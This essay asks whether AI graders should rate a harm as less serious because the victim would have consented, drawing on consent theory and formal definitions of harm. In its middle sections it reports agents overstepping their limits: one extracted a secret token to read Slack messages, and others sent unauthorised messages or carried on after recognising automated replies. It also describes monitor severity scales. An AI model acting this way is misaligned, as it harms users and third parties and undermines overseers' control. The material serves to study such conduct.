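# Should AI systems judge a harm less serious because the victim would have accepted it?

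## The question and the terms it needs

People judging how serious a harmful act was often consider what the person affected would have said about it. A man borrows his neighbour's ladder while she is away and says in his defence that she would have lent it. A surgeon operates on an unconscious patient who would have wanted the operation. Nobody asked the neighbour or the patient, so the defence relies on an answer that the affected party (the person the act falls on, not whoever acts or gives the instruction) never gave. AI systems now grade the seriousness of acts too, including those of other AI systems, and they can reason in the same way. The question is whether they should lower the grade because the affected party would have accepted the act. In this report, a discount is such a reduction, and an automated grader is an AI system that assigns the grade.

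### The case of Mara

A friend of Mara's tells an AI assistant to organise a surprise party for her. The assistant needs an address for the invitations, finds Mara's home address on a private list it can open, and sends the address to twenty guests without anyone asking Mara. Afterwards, a second AI system grades the incident from 0 (nothing wrong) to 10 (grave), and the friend adds a note telling the grader that Mara would have been happy with what the assistant did.

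The case is small on purpose. The motive is kind, and asking had a real cost, since any question about the party would have given it away. (Someone could still have asked her in a general way whether she minded people having her address.) What the case leaves open is Mara herself, who comes in four versions:

- *Willing Mara* would have agreed if someone had asked her, and has no complaint.
- *Unwilling Mara* would have refused. A former colleague once turned up at her old flat, and she has been careful with her address ever since.
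- *Slighted Mara* would have agreed if someone had asked her, and resents that nobody did.
- *Resigned Mara* would have agreed, but only because people have ignored her wishes for so long that she no longer expects an objection to count.

The friend's note is false of unwilling Mara. The other three would all have answered yes to the same question, so a grader who has only the note cannot tell them apart. The "it" in the note is also ambiguous, because slighted Mara is happy for the guests to have her address but unhappy about how they got it.

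### Harm, wrong, culpability and severity

A harm is a setback to a person's welfare or interests. Mara is harmed if one guest passes the address on and the former colleague appears at her door. A wrong is a breach of what others owe a person, whether or not it leaves her worse off. Culpability is how much someone is to blame for an act, given what they knew and intended. Whether software can be to blame is disputed, but graders of AI systems assess something close to culpability when they read a model's written reasoning for signs of intent.

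These three are easier to separate than everyday talk suggests. The legal scholar Kenneth W. Simons, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, describes two people who agree to arm-wrestle. One injures the other's arm, which is a harm but not a wrong. Reading someone's diary is a wrong without a harm if the owner never finds out and never suffers for it.

A person can also be blameworthy without having wronged the victim. In another of Simons's examples, an escape artist announces that anyone may punch him in the stomach at a certain time and place. An envious magician who hasn't heard the announcement finds him there, braced for a blow, and punches him. The magician is culpable, and Simons thinks he might even be guilty of a criminal attempt, but he has not committed battery, because the escape artist was willing.

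Severity is the grade that someone gives an act for how serious it is, and it may mix harm, wrong and blame in any proportion. Suppose the automated grader returns a 4 for each of these incidents:

- Mara gave the assistant her address to send out. A guest leaked it, and she spent a frightening evening with the former colleague outside her door.
- The assistant took the address from the private list without asking. No guest misused it, and Mara never learned where they had got it.
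- The assistant took the address in the belief that Mara had forbidden it. Unknown to the assistant, she had changed her mind that morning and told her sister that any friend of hers could have it.

The first 4 measures harm, the second measures wrong, and the third measures culpability, but nobody could tell that from the number. A discount is ambiguous in the same way. If the grader lowers a 4 to a 2 because of the friend's note, the grader may have concluded that Mara suffered less, that the assistant owed her less, or that the assistant was less to blame. Each conclusion needs a different argument. The conclusion about blame also depends on timing. The note reached the grader after the event, and what Mara would have said can hardly excuse an assistant that had no idea of it when it acted.

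### Kinds of consent

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual consent | Permission or willingness that the affected party really had, whether stated or shown by conduct | Mara tells her friend to send the guests her address. |
| Tacit consent | A form of actual consent, given by silence or conduct where the person could freely have objected | A chair proposes to meet next Thursday unless someone objects, and nobody does. |
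| Apparent consent | A reasonable belief, possibly mistaken, that the affected party actually consents | Mara's sister reports that Mara said yes, but the sister misheard. |
| Hypothetical consent | Consent that the affected party never gave and would have given under stated conditions | Nobody asked Mara, who would have said yes. |

The distinction between actual and hypothetical consent is the most important one in Mara's case. On Simons's account of American tort law, actual consent is a state of mind, and the person who acts need not know of it. He cites a standard illustration in which a man tells one neighbour that he is glad for all of them to use his swimming pool, and another neighbour, who has not heard this, goes for a swim. The swimmer has the owner's consent. By the same reasoning, if Mara had told her sister that any friend could have her address, she would have consented even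 if the assistant did not know it.

None of the four Maras has made such a decision. Each is only disposed to answer in a certain way if asked. Simons warns against treating this disposition as actual consent, because people who are asleep or unconscious would then be consenting to many things.

Claims about hypothetical consent also need to state the conditions under which people would consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons (not the Simons above) distinguishes three versions in his entry on consent in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998). Ideal consent is what fully rational people would agree to. Counterfactual consent is what real people could or would have agreed to if someone had pressed them for an answer. Dispositional consent is what real people would have agreed to had they been able, and the usual example is an unconscious patient who needs treatment. Simmons regards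 only dispositional consent as a genuine justification by consent. He argues that appeals to the other two show that an arrangement is good or acceptable for reasons unrelated to anyone's agreement.

Mara's case fits this scheme badly. She was awake and easy to reach, so she was able to consent in the ordinary sense, and the only reason not to ask her was the wish to surprise her. Philosophers disagree about whether any hypothetical consent carries moral weight. The law accepts a restricted form, presumed consent, for some acts where asking was not feasible or not expected.

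Even when someone says yes, their consent is not always binding. Simmons lists five requirements for binding consent: the person must know the crucial facts, intend to consent, be competent, act voluntarily, and agree to something of an acceptable kind. Resigned Mara may not be acting voluntarily. Simmons's examples of involuntary consent are coercion, undue influence, exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage. Nobody is threatening Mara, but she has been overruled for years, and it is hard to say whether that belongs on the list.

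A preference is different from a permission, though the two often go together and are easy to confuse. Simons illustrates the difference with a host who invites an acquaintance to dinner out of obligation, hoping that he will decline. If the guest comes, he is not trespassing, because the host gave him permission despite not wanting him there. A person may also be delighted by something she never permitted. Read literally, the friend's note about Mara reports a hypothetical preference (what she would have wanted) and leaves open whether she would have given permission.

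### Where AI systems grade harm today

The most familiar setting is content moderation, where software reads posts, messages or a chatbot's replies and labels the ones that break a rule. Developers use the same technique on unreleased models. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, OpenAI had the new model write a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations, then labelled the results automatically. The company estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would violate its harassment policy.

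Labels can also sort whole events. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of reported AI events that separates "incidents", where harm has occurred, from "hazards", where harm is only plausible. The OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) classifies the model's release as a hazard because nobody had yet reported any harm from it. The distinction depends only on harm, so it would not capture a wrong that did no damage.

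Language models also grade the work of other language models. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that reasoning models can review conversations and detect subtle human signals that an AI system misbehaved, even when the user had not noticed anything wrong. Such a grader already judges a person's interests without asking that person.

Finally, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser) have to judge whether their own next step is acceptable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a confirmation policy that tells the model when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before it makes a purchase or sends certain messages. In deliberately difficult workplace tests, the model sent unauthorised external communications in 1.7% of cases without the policy and 1.4% with it. Because the approval comes from the user, an assistant that followed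 such a policy exactly would have checked with Mara's friend before sending out her address, and could then have sent it without asking Mara.

Asking for permission does not help much if the agent treats any reply as permission. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose findings appear in the same card, put Astra through simulated hacking exercises. The model often (81%) tried to ask the user for permission, but sometimes (27%) carried on after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning showed it had recognised the messages as automated. An automated message is not actual consent, and an agent that knows the message is automated cannot claim apparent consent either.

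### A published severity scale

The Astra card also contains a severity scale. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, had Astra produce the final turn of each, and used an AI monitor to grade any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers misaligned behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". OpenAI's examples include deleting cloud data without the user's approval, disabling monitoring systems, and uploading potentially sensitive material, including personal data, to unapproved services. Level 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. Astra received 34 flags at level 3, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. Neither received any at level 4.

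The stated criteria include the user's approval and objection, which are closely related to consent, but do not mention consent itself. The test at level 3 is hypothetical, since it depends on what a reasonable user *would* object to. But the affected party is not always the user. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and the model extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat program. OpenAI describes the fault as the model's failure to request the user's authorisation, and does not mention the people who had written the messages.

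In Mara's case, the level 3 wording directs a grader's attention to her friend, who wanted the invitations sent and has no objection. The grader could therefore give a low number even if Mara was unwilling, though the example about personal data might raise it. It would be unfair to hold this against OpenAI, which designed the scale for coding work inside one company. But the scale does show the mixture described earlier. Level 4 depends on what the model was trying to do, which is closer to culpability, while level 3 depends on someone's likely objection, which might be to a harm, a wrong or both.

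The organisation METR evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, and scores each separately for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception. Each score has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, and a Claude model then places the incident within its tier. The cases are again judged against the user's intentions, and METR's summary of the method does not mention the consent of other people.

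### Three questions to keep apart

Whether an act was permissible is a separate question from how serious it was. Permissibility is a yes-or-no question, which the assistant faced before it sent anything, while seriousness is a matter of degree and comes up once the act is done. Taking a colleague's pen without asking may be impermissible but barely serious, and an emergency amputation may be entirely permissible even though the patient loses a leg. What Mara would have said might bear on permissibility, on seriousness, on both or on neither.

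The remaining question is who may decide these things. In the running case, the friend whose instructions led to the incident also supplied the evidence about Mara. In practice, the company that built the system often decides. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes a process in which any OpenAI employee may flag an incident, and the company's investigators then assess what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to disclose it. Mara is easy to reach once the party is over, but someone would still have to decide whether her answer fixes the grade or only counts as evidence for it.

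## What preferences do to harm and what consent does to wrong

What the grade measures determines how far Mara's answer settles it. If harming someone means leaving her with less of what she wants, Mara can say almost conclusively whether the assistant harmed her. If it means damaging her health, safety or prospects, she could be mistaken. Whether the assistant also wronged her depends on what she permitted.

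### Harm as a loss by the person's own lights

On the preference-based account, an act harms someone to the extent that it leaves her preferences less satisfied than they would otherwise have been. The word "otherwise" makes harm a comparison with something that never happened. The best-known version of that comparison is the counterfactual comparative account, which Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, call the most widely accepted definition of harm. An act harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. The preference-based account adds that how well off she is depends on how far she gets what she prefers. As a formula:

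harm = max(0, U(alternative) − U(actual))

U is utility, a number that measures how well a situation satisfies the person's preferences. The "max" keeps the result from going below zero, so an act that leaves her better off counts as harmless.

Some invented numbers, on a scale from 0 to 10, illustrate how this works for Mara. We can compare what the assistant did with two alternatives. It could have sent nothing, and there would have been no party. Or it could have asked Mara in general terms whether people may have her address, and booked a café if she said no.

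| | Address sent without asking | No party | Asked first | Harm compared with no party | Harm compared with asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing Mara | 8 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Slighted Mara | 6 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Unwilling Mara | 3 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4 |

If the friend's note is true of willing Mara, there was never any harm to discount. The note is evidence about whether harm occurred. Slighted Mara's case is harder because the result depends on which alternative we compare it with. She is glad of the party, so she is better off than she would have been without one, but she is two points worse off than if somebody had asked.

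Unwilling Mara scores 3 even if all twenty guests are discreet and she never hears about the list, because she did not want these people to have her address and they have it. Resigned Mara has no row because it is unclear whether to score the preferences she has now or the ones she would have if people had listened to her.

### Harm as damage, whatever the person wants

Rival accounts start from things that are bad for people regardless of their preferences. Richens and colleagues discuss two such accounts, by Elizabeth Harman and Matthew Hanser. Harman holds that one person harms another by causing pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. Hanser holds that a person suffers harm when she loses some quantity of a basic good. In *The Wrongness of Rape* (2000), the legal philosophers Gardner and Shute follow Joseph Raz in treating harm as a worsening of someone's prospects.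 On their account, a competent dentist causes pain without doing harm, but someone whose smutty office jokes wear down a colleague's confidence does harm her.

On the prospects view, the unwilling Mara has not been harmed as long as the guests are discreet. The accounts can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose a coach secretly doubles the dose of a drug for an athlete who cares more about medals than about his liver. The coach may have done him a favour by the athlete's own preferences, but those preferences don't reduce the damage to his liver.

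Both approaches face counterexamples. Richens and colleagues object to lists of bad states with the case of a thief who steals half of someone's lottery winnings. Owning half a jackpot is not a bad state, yet the thief has harmed the winner. Defining harm as a worsening of someone's prospects would cover this case, since the winner could have done more with the whole sum. The coach's athlete is a typical counterexample to defining harm by preferences.

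Accounts of the second kind leave less room for a discount. If a burn disables someone's hand, the hand is still disabled even if she would have accepted the burn. These accounts do leave some room because, as Gardner and Shute point out, many harms depend on how the victim herself evaluates what someone did to her, including humiliation, lost trust and a lost sense of security. A person who would have agreed to the act may be harmed less in these ways. But that is a reason to find out how Mara took the news, which is better evidence than a guess about what she would have said beforehand.

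### Formal definitions of harm for AI

Software that is supposed to avoid harm needs a definition of harm it can compute. Richens and colleagues motivate theirs with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% of patients survive, so an algorithm that compares only survival rates cannot distinguish the treatments, although doctors favour treatment 1. Richens and colleagues' explanation is that treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it. Treatment 2 does this to 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered on their own.

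Richens and colleagues define harm by adding probabilities to the formula above. A causal model uses what the agent did and what followed to estimate what would have followed from a "default action", and the harm is the average shortfall. Preferences enter through U, which belongs to the "user", their term for the person whom the act makes better or worse off. In Mara's case the user in the ordinary sense is her friend, so a developer who took the word literally would compute the harm to the wrong person. U may depend on the action as well as its outcome, so slighted Mara's dislike of not being asked can count.

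Harms and benefits stay separate in this framework. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a guest passes willing Mara's address to someone who then frightens her at her door, lowering her utility to 1. Compared with no party, the expected harm is 0.01 × (5 − 1) = 0.04 and the expected benefit is 0.99 × (8 − 5) = 2.97. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the change in expected utility, here 2.93. An agent that only maximises expected utility will therefore accept any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit. A harm-averse agent subtracts some multiple of the expected harm from the expected utility before choosing. Richens and colleagues applied this to a model of dosing for the drug aripiprazole and found that a slightly lower dose cut the expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%.

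The definition does not specify the default action. Suppose a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1 gives nothing, and the patient dies. A passer-by with no duty of care also does nothing, and another patient dies. Richens and colleagues find that the doctor did harm, because the doctor's default was to give treatment 1, and that the passer-by did not, because the passer-by's default was to do nothing. The two omissions are physically alike, so the difference comes entirely from what each person owed the patient. The measure of harm therefore depends on a prior judgment about wrongs.

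In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) instead use a default *utility*, a level of welfare below which an outcome counts as bad. They say an act harms someone if the outcome falls below that level and choosing the act over some alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one. They illustrate the choice of level with a diner who leaves no tip. An American waiter depends on tips and nearly always gets one, so the diner harms him. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the diner merely fails to benefit the waiter.

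*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) measures harm by subtracting the actual utility from either the default utility or the utility of the better alternative, whichever is lower. It also compares each treatment with every available option, whereas Richens and colleagues compare it only with the default. The figure for treatment 1 becomes 16%, because it leaves 20% of patients to die and treatment 2 would have cured four fifths of them. The figure for treatment 2 becomes 20%, because it now counts as the cause of every death it brings about, including those of patients whom the disease would have killed.

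Each group has found awkward results in the other's work. Beckers and colleagues point out that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues can answer that a hospital has a duty to treat and so needs a different default, but then the duty largely determines what counts as harm. Richens and colleagues' own counterexample is a drowning soldier whose officer stays on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter would have fired if the officer had attempted a rescue, and a second fires because he did not. The soldier would have died either way. Beckers and colleagues' test for causation still lets one imagine the rescue while holding fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, so the officer's inaction counts as harming the soldier.

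Neither definition includes consent as an input. Richens and colleagues list the inputs as a causal model, a utility function, a default and, optionally, a restriction to certain causal paths. Beckers and colleagues discuss a hospital that could save five patients by killing a healthy passer-by, Billy, for his organs. They use everyone's current state of health as the default, which gives the intuitive verdict that taking Billy's organs harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. The calculation would be the same if Billy had volunteered, unless volunteering changed his utilities or the default.

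Beckers and colleagues usually use the affected person's own utility function, but they would allow the parent's instead when a parent refuses a child ice cream. Their formalism therefore suits either a preference-based or an interest-based account of harm, and a developer has to choose between them.

Hypothetical consent can still affect the measured harm through the choice of default. Suppose the assistant sends Mara's address without asking, though she would have agreed, and the guest who frightens her turns up. Compared with sending nothing, her utility drops from 5 to 1, a harm of 4. If the default is instead asking first, the harm is zero, because she would have said yes, the same guest would have leaked the address, and she would have ended up at 1 anyway. Both calculations are legitimate, since the first measures the harm of sending the address and the second measures the harm of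 failing to ask. But a grader that ran only the second would fully discount a frightening evening that happened, because of consent she never gave. Beckers and colleagues' formula avoids this here because, with the default utility at 5, sending nothing remains among the alternatives and the harm stays at 4.

Later work has mostly changed where people apply the comparison. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines a "counterfactual harm gap" as how much more utility an AI system would itself expect from a baseline decision than from the one it is considering. The paper also shows that outsiders can roughly infer this expectation from data on the system's behaviour. An agent's expectations bear on both culpability and harm, so a grader could use the gap to assess either.

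*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to systems that learn from rewards over a series of steps. It compares an action with an alternative that does worse on average, and defines the harm rate as the share of individuals who are worse off under the better action. If assistants sent out a hundred people's addresses, and ninety were delighted but the other ten, including the unwilling Mara, were worse off, the average could look excellent while the harm rate would be 10%. The definitions in both papers compare outcomes or utilities and don't mention consent.

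### Consent as a power to release others from duties

The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd wrote that consent turns "a theft into a gift, and a trespass into a dinner party". Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, quotes the line and says consent may not be quite that magical, but it does change what other people may do. Philosophers call consent, like promising, a normative power, which is the ability to change rights and duties directly by willing the change or by communicating that one wills it.

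Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, uses a borrowed car to explain how consent works. Everyone has a duty not to take the owner's car. When the owner agrees to lend it to a friend, she waives her right and the friend's duty ends. Consent removes only the wrong of acting without it, so taking the car might still be wrong for another reason, such as leaving the owner's family stranded.

Enoch argues that people have the power to consent because it helps them run their own lives. He divides autonomy into nonalienation, which is living by one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty, which is having the last word. A policy can fit someone's values perfectly and still violate her sovereignty if she did not agree to it. On his view, sovereignty is almost the same as the power to consent. Renzo, following David Owens, adds that people have an interest in controlling whether others wrong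 them, apart from any interest in what others do. For example, someone might lend a friend a car to strengthen the friendship and not care whether the friend ever drives it.

Philosophers disagree about what a person has to do to consent. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan defend the mental state view, on which consent is complete once she has privately waived her claim, and telling others only informs them of it. Joseph Raz, Tom Dougherty and others hold the behavioural view, on which her claim remains in force until she communicates the waiver. Some behaviouralists require only that she try to communicate it.

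Much of the argument over whether consent requires communication relies on analogy. Dougherty compares consent with promising, which requires communication, and Alexander and Ferzan compare it with abandoning property, which does not. Renzo objects that both analogies are circular. He asks instead what the power to consent is for. If it exists to give people control over what others owe them, it should not fail because an email giving permission landed in a spam folder. That counts against requiring the other person to receive the message, but not against requiring an attempt to communicate.

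Victor Tadros defends the weaker requirement. He argues that a duty limits what someone may treat as an option when deciding what to do. Releasing a person from a duty therefore means trying to change their deliberation, and nobody can intend to do that without trying to communicate with them. Renzo replies with the example of a father who sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from the father's car. The father can't contact his son, but he doesn't want him to become a thief, so he decides that his son may have the money. Renzo thinks the father has consented, although he concedes that the son still acts disrespectfully and that many readers will call this forgiveness instead.

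Renzo's own position is between these two views. Full consent requires the mental state, and the person who acts must also be somewhat sensitive to it. With the mental state alone, consent is "defective". It still works as consent, but the person who acts owes something, such as an apology or an explanation. If Mara tells only her sister that any friend can have her address, American tort law counts that as consent. The assistant would have defective consent on Renzo's view and none on the behavioural view.

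None of this supports the friend's note, because willing Mara never waived anything, privately or aloud. She never used this power, so if what she *would* have said reduces the wrong, it must do so in some other way.

### Harm without wrong, and wrong without harm

A football tackle within the rules that breaks a player's leg harms him without wronging him, as in Simons's example of an arm-wrestling injury. The tackle counts as a harm on every account discussed here, since it worsens the player's prospects for the season and leaves his preferences less satisfied.

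Consent may remove a wrong or only justify it. In *Sex, Reasons, Pro Tanto Wronging, and the Structure of Rape Liability*, Greasley (2020) discusses what John Gardner called the remainders thesis, on which a justified wrong remains regrettable. Violence in self-defence is the usual example, since it would have been better if nobody had needed it. Michelle Dempsey and Jonathan Herring apply the thesis to surgery, because doctors should always prefer a less invasive method where one exists, and they extend it to consensual sex. Greasley finds that extension strained, because it makes sense to regret that an operation was necessary but would be odd to regret welcome sex in that way. Her distinction helps graders with cases like a broken leg in a fair match, where there is plenty to regret because of the harm, but a grader should not count it a second time as a wrong.

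Wrongs without harm are more controversial. In Arthur Ripstein's well-known example, a stranger lets himself into someone's house while she is out, naps on her bed and leaves no trace. In a far graver case from Gardner and Shute, a man rapes an unconscious woman who never learns of it. She is not injured, he tells nobody, and a bus kills him as he leaves. The rape worsens nobody's prospects, yet it is plainly wrong, so its wrongness cannot consist in harm. Gardner and Shute regard this very unusual case as the central one because it shows the wrong separately from any harm.

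The obvious reply is that the act still sets back an interest. The householder has an interest in deciding who enters her home, and the woman has a much stronger interest in deciding who touches her body, whether or not they find out. Gardner and Shute consider a version of this reply in which the violation is itself the harm. They reject it partly because it seems to imply that the victim is now damaged, which they think is uncomfortably close to old ideas about fallen women. They also see no benefit in stretching the idea of harm that far.

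The preference-based account offers a less objectionable form of the reply. The householder preferred to have no strangers in her bed, and one was there. This doesn't imply that she was damaged in any way. But a second argument of Gardner and Shute's applies here too. Victims who discover what someone has done to them are usually distressed, and their distress is reasonable. If the act were wrong only because of the distress, they would have had nothing to be distressed about. The wrong must therefore come before the distress and explain it. It also seems to explain the householder's preference, which presumably reflects her belief that strangers have no right to be in her house.

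Suppose instead that the householder is easy-going and would have been amused by the nap. Her preferences are no less satisfied, so on the preference-based account there is no harm. But the stranger still had no right to be there, because he had no permission and her easy-going nature did not give him any. A grader could therefore lower the harm to zero without showing that the wrong was any less serious.

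However, a grader cannot tell how serious a wrong is from the absence of consent alone. Gardner and Shute note that shaking someone's hand or stripping her wallpaper can also be wrong without consent, but nobody would consider these as serious as rape. The difference in seriousness must come from something else, such as the importance of what the person was entitled to control. A grader that checked only for consent would rate the nap and the rape as equally serious.

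### Preferences that adapt to mistreatment

The preference-based account is weakest for people who have learned to want less. Enoch traces the term "adaptive preference" to Jon Elster, who used the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Enoch's second example is a teenager who longs to compose, finds she lacks the talent, and comes to prefer philosophy. His third, which goes back to reports by Serene Khader, is a woman in a highly conservative society who starves herself so that her husband can eat more than he needs, and prefers to do so.

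If harm is unsatisfied preference, a husband seems not to harm his wife by taking her food when she was raised to accept it. Worse, the more completely her upbringing has shaped her preferences, the less anyone can harm her by continuing the treatment. An AI system could likewise lower its own harm score by shaping what its users want. Enoch thinks consent shaped by such an upbringing can itself be a sign of how deep the oppression goes.

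A defender of the preference-based account can explain away some of these cases by asking which options the person is comparing. Enoch complains that writers who use such examples, including Martha Nussbaum, leave this out. If the teenager always ranked composing first, philosophy second and law third, then choosing philosophy over law involves no adaptation. Her preference is adaptive in an interesting sense only if she now claims that she would choose philosophy even if she could compose. A woman who joins a polygamous marriage because her community offers nothing better has likewise chosen the best of some bad options. An analyst can still count those bad options as a loss by comparing them with what she would have liked.

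Reported happiness can mislead in a similar way. Enoch cites evidence, via Peter Railton, that patients with permanent colostomies are happier than they expected to be but would still rather not have them. A grader that inferred harm from mood would underestimate what these patients had lost, because their moods have adapted.

Resigned Mara may be one of the people who choose among bad options, since she could say yes and still wish that the guests did not have her address. If so, her yes does not reflect her preference, and a careful grader would find harm that is missing from the friend's note. The harder case is Mara in another ten years, when she might truly not care who has her address and would not care even if people began to listen.

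In her case, the preference-based account must either accept that there is no harm or count preferences she does not have. These are usually the preferences she would have if she were better informed or had lived under fairer conditions, an approach philosophers call idealisation. Enoch instead looks at how the preference was formed. He argues that preferences formed through injustice are less autonomous, and that this affects how much satisfying them adds to a person's well-being. On his approach, Mara's contentment would count for something, but for less than that of someone whose family had always listened to her. Interest-based accounts more easily explain the harm to the starving woman, who is malnourished whatever she prefers, but they are less helpful in the case of an address that nobody misuses.

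Setting such preferences aside can also be disrespectful. It implies that a grown woman does not know what is good for her, and the people who do it have never had to live with her choices. Enoch takes this worry seriously, though he is mainly concerned with interference. Taking away the best of someone's bad options, without addressing why the others are worse, adds an insult to the harm she already suffers. It is also very hard to find out whether a preference is adaptive, rests on a false belief or is a sensible compromise, and he thinks that even inquiring may be morally unacceptable.

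The objection is strongest against someone who would stop the woman from giving her food away. It is weaker against a grader that refuses to reduce the husband's grade, since this judges him and takes no option away from her. Some disrespect may remain, particularly if the grader announces that her wishes do not count. A grader can avoid most of it by recording her stated preference without counting it in favor of the person who benefits from it.

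## Whether consent that was never given can matter

An unconscious patient arrives at the emergency room and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need a patient's consent for a transfusion, which she can't give. It seems clear that they should go ahead anyway, and the law generally allows it. The natural explanation is that she would have consented if she had been awake. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, starts from this case because that explanation is hard to do without and surprisingly hard to defend.

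Two of his other cases have the same form. In one, a man is about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unstable, and a bystander who doesn't speak his language holds him back. The justification is that the man would have agreed to this if he had known. In the other, a citizen who never accepted the state's authority is supposedly bound by it because he would have accepted it if he had been rational. Mara's friend makes the same kind of claim, with the condition "if someone had asked her".

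### A power that nobody used

The best-known objection comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. John Rawls had argued that principles of justice are the ones people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that an agreement people only would have made is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker kind of contract. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, calls this the standard indictment and gives an example. If Stark agrees to pay a man $25 for weeding her garden and then doesn't pay, he has a right to the money. If he weeds it unasked and then tells her that she would have agreed to the price, she owes him nothing, even if he is right.

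The gardener's claim fails because agreeing is a power that changes nothing until it is used. If a company director could have signed a cheque, and would have, but didn't, the bill is still unpaid. Enoch compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which does nothing for someone who is thirsty.

The dispute about whether consent requires communication makes no difference here. Even on the view that consent is a mental state, the person must actually be in that state, and the unconscious patient has formed no attitude to this transfusion.

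Hypothetical consent is not a kind of consent, but it could still matter in some other way, and Enoch complains that philosophers have considered too few of these ways. It might give a doctor a reason to act, or cancel a reason against acting, without making a forbidden act permissible. It might also matter by degrees.

### The Transitivity Argument

Dworkin made a second point in the same passage. If someone would have agreed to a rule, there must be reasons why, and those reasons may also make it fair to apply the rule to him. His hypothetical agreement then adds nothing. Enoch turns this into what he calls the Transitivity Argument. Applied to the transfusion, it goes as follows:

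1. The doctors may give the transfusion in virtue of the fact that the patient would have consented.
2. She would have consented in virtue of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. "In virtue of" is transitive. If A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. Therefore, the doctors may give the transfusion in virtue of the underlying reasons.
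5. Therefore, her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the transfusion.

Defenders of hypothetical consent believe premise 1, and the critic accepts it only for the sake of argument. Anyone who denied premise 2 would have to say that the patient would have consented for no reason. Enoch finds this implausible because of how we choose the imaginary situation in which to consult her. Out of infinitely many, we choose one in which she is awake because she could then respond to the considerations that matter.

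Premise 3 is easier to attack. Suppose the patient would have accepted the transfusion because she believes, wrongly, that new blood improves the memory. Her belief would cause her to say yes, but it would not justify anything. "In virtue of" would then refer to causation in premise 2 and justification in premise 1, so the two premises could not be chained together. Enoch accepts this objection but does not rely on it, since people often have good reasons for what they would agree to. In the citizen's case, the condition that he is rational more or less guarantees that he has such reasons.

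### Hypothetical consent as evidence

Even if the argument succeeds, it can be useful to know what someone would have said. Enoch's example is a Christian who asks what Jesus would do. She may treat the answer as a sign, perhaps a conclusive one, of what is right on other grounds, without thinking that an act is right *because* Jesus would do it. Tom Dougherty suggested to Enoch that small everyday cases might work the same way, such as gently touching a sleeping train passenger to wake her at the last stop. The fact that she would have agreed may only indicate that waking her does her a favour.

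On this reading, the note from Mara's friend is evidence of something else, perhaps that the party was good for her or that she doesn't much mind who has her address. A grader could give it some weight, but would have to drop it when better evidence came in, such as Mara's own account the next day. The grader also couldn't count the note twice, as a sign that she suffered little and as a separate reason to judge the harm less serious.

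Enoch wants hypothetical consent to matter as more than evidence, as actual consent clearly does. A car owner who agrees to lend her car is not giving evidence that lending it is a good idea. But he has to avoid two problems, which he describes using Jeremy Waldron's distinction between theories that base consent on a person's will and those that base it on her reasons. If hypothetical consent matters because of the patient's will, the problem is that she never exercised it. If it matters because of her reasons, those reasons seem to be enough without the consent.

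### Different reasons for the same answer

He replies to the Transitivity Argument by accepting everything up to step 4 and denying that step 5 follows. He borrows the idea from the philosophy of science. A biologist might explain a process by a substance's solubility in water. The substance dissolves because of its physical structure, but several other structures would also have made it soluble, with the same biological result, so philosophers call solubility multiply realisable. Solubility is the better explanation because it leaves out details that make no difference. If the step from 4 to 5 were valid, chemistry could never explain anything in biology, since physics underlies both.

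The unconscious patient might have said yes because she fears death, because she does whatever doctors tell her, or because she has a philosophy paper to finish. If the transfusion would be permissible in each of these cases, and only if she would have said yes, then the fact that matters to the doctors is that she would have agreed, whatever her reason. Actual consent works in much the same way, since the owner who lends her car does not have to explain why. Enoch adds that the patient's reason for wanting the transfusion need not be the doctors' reason for giving it. She may want to finish her paper, but the doctors may have no interest in philosophy, and they are permitted to proceed because she would have agreed.

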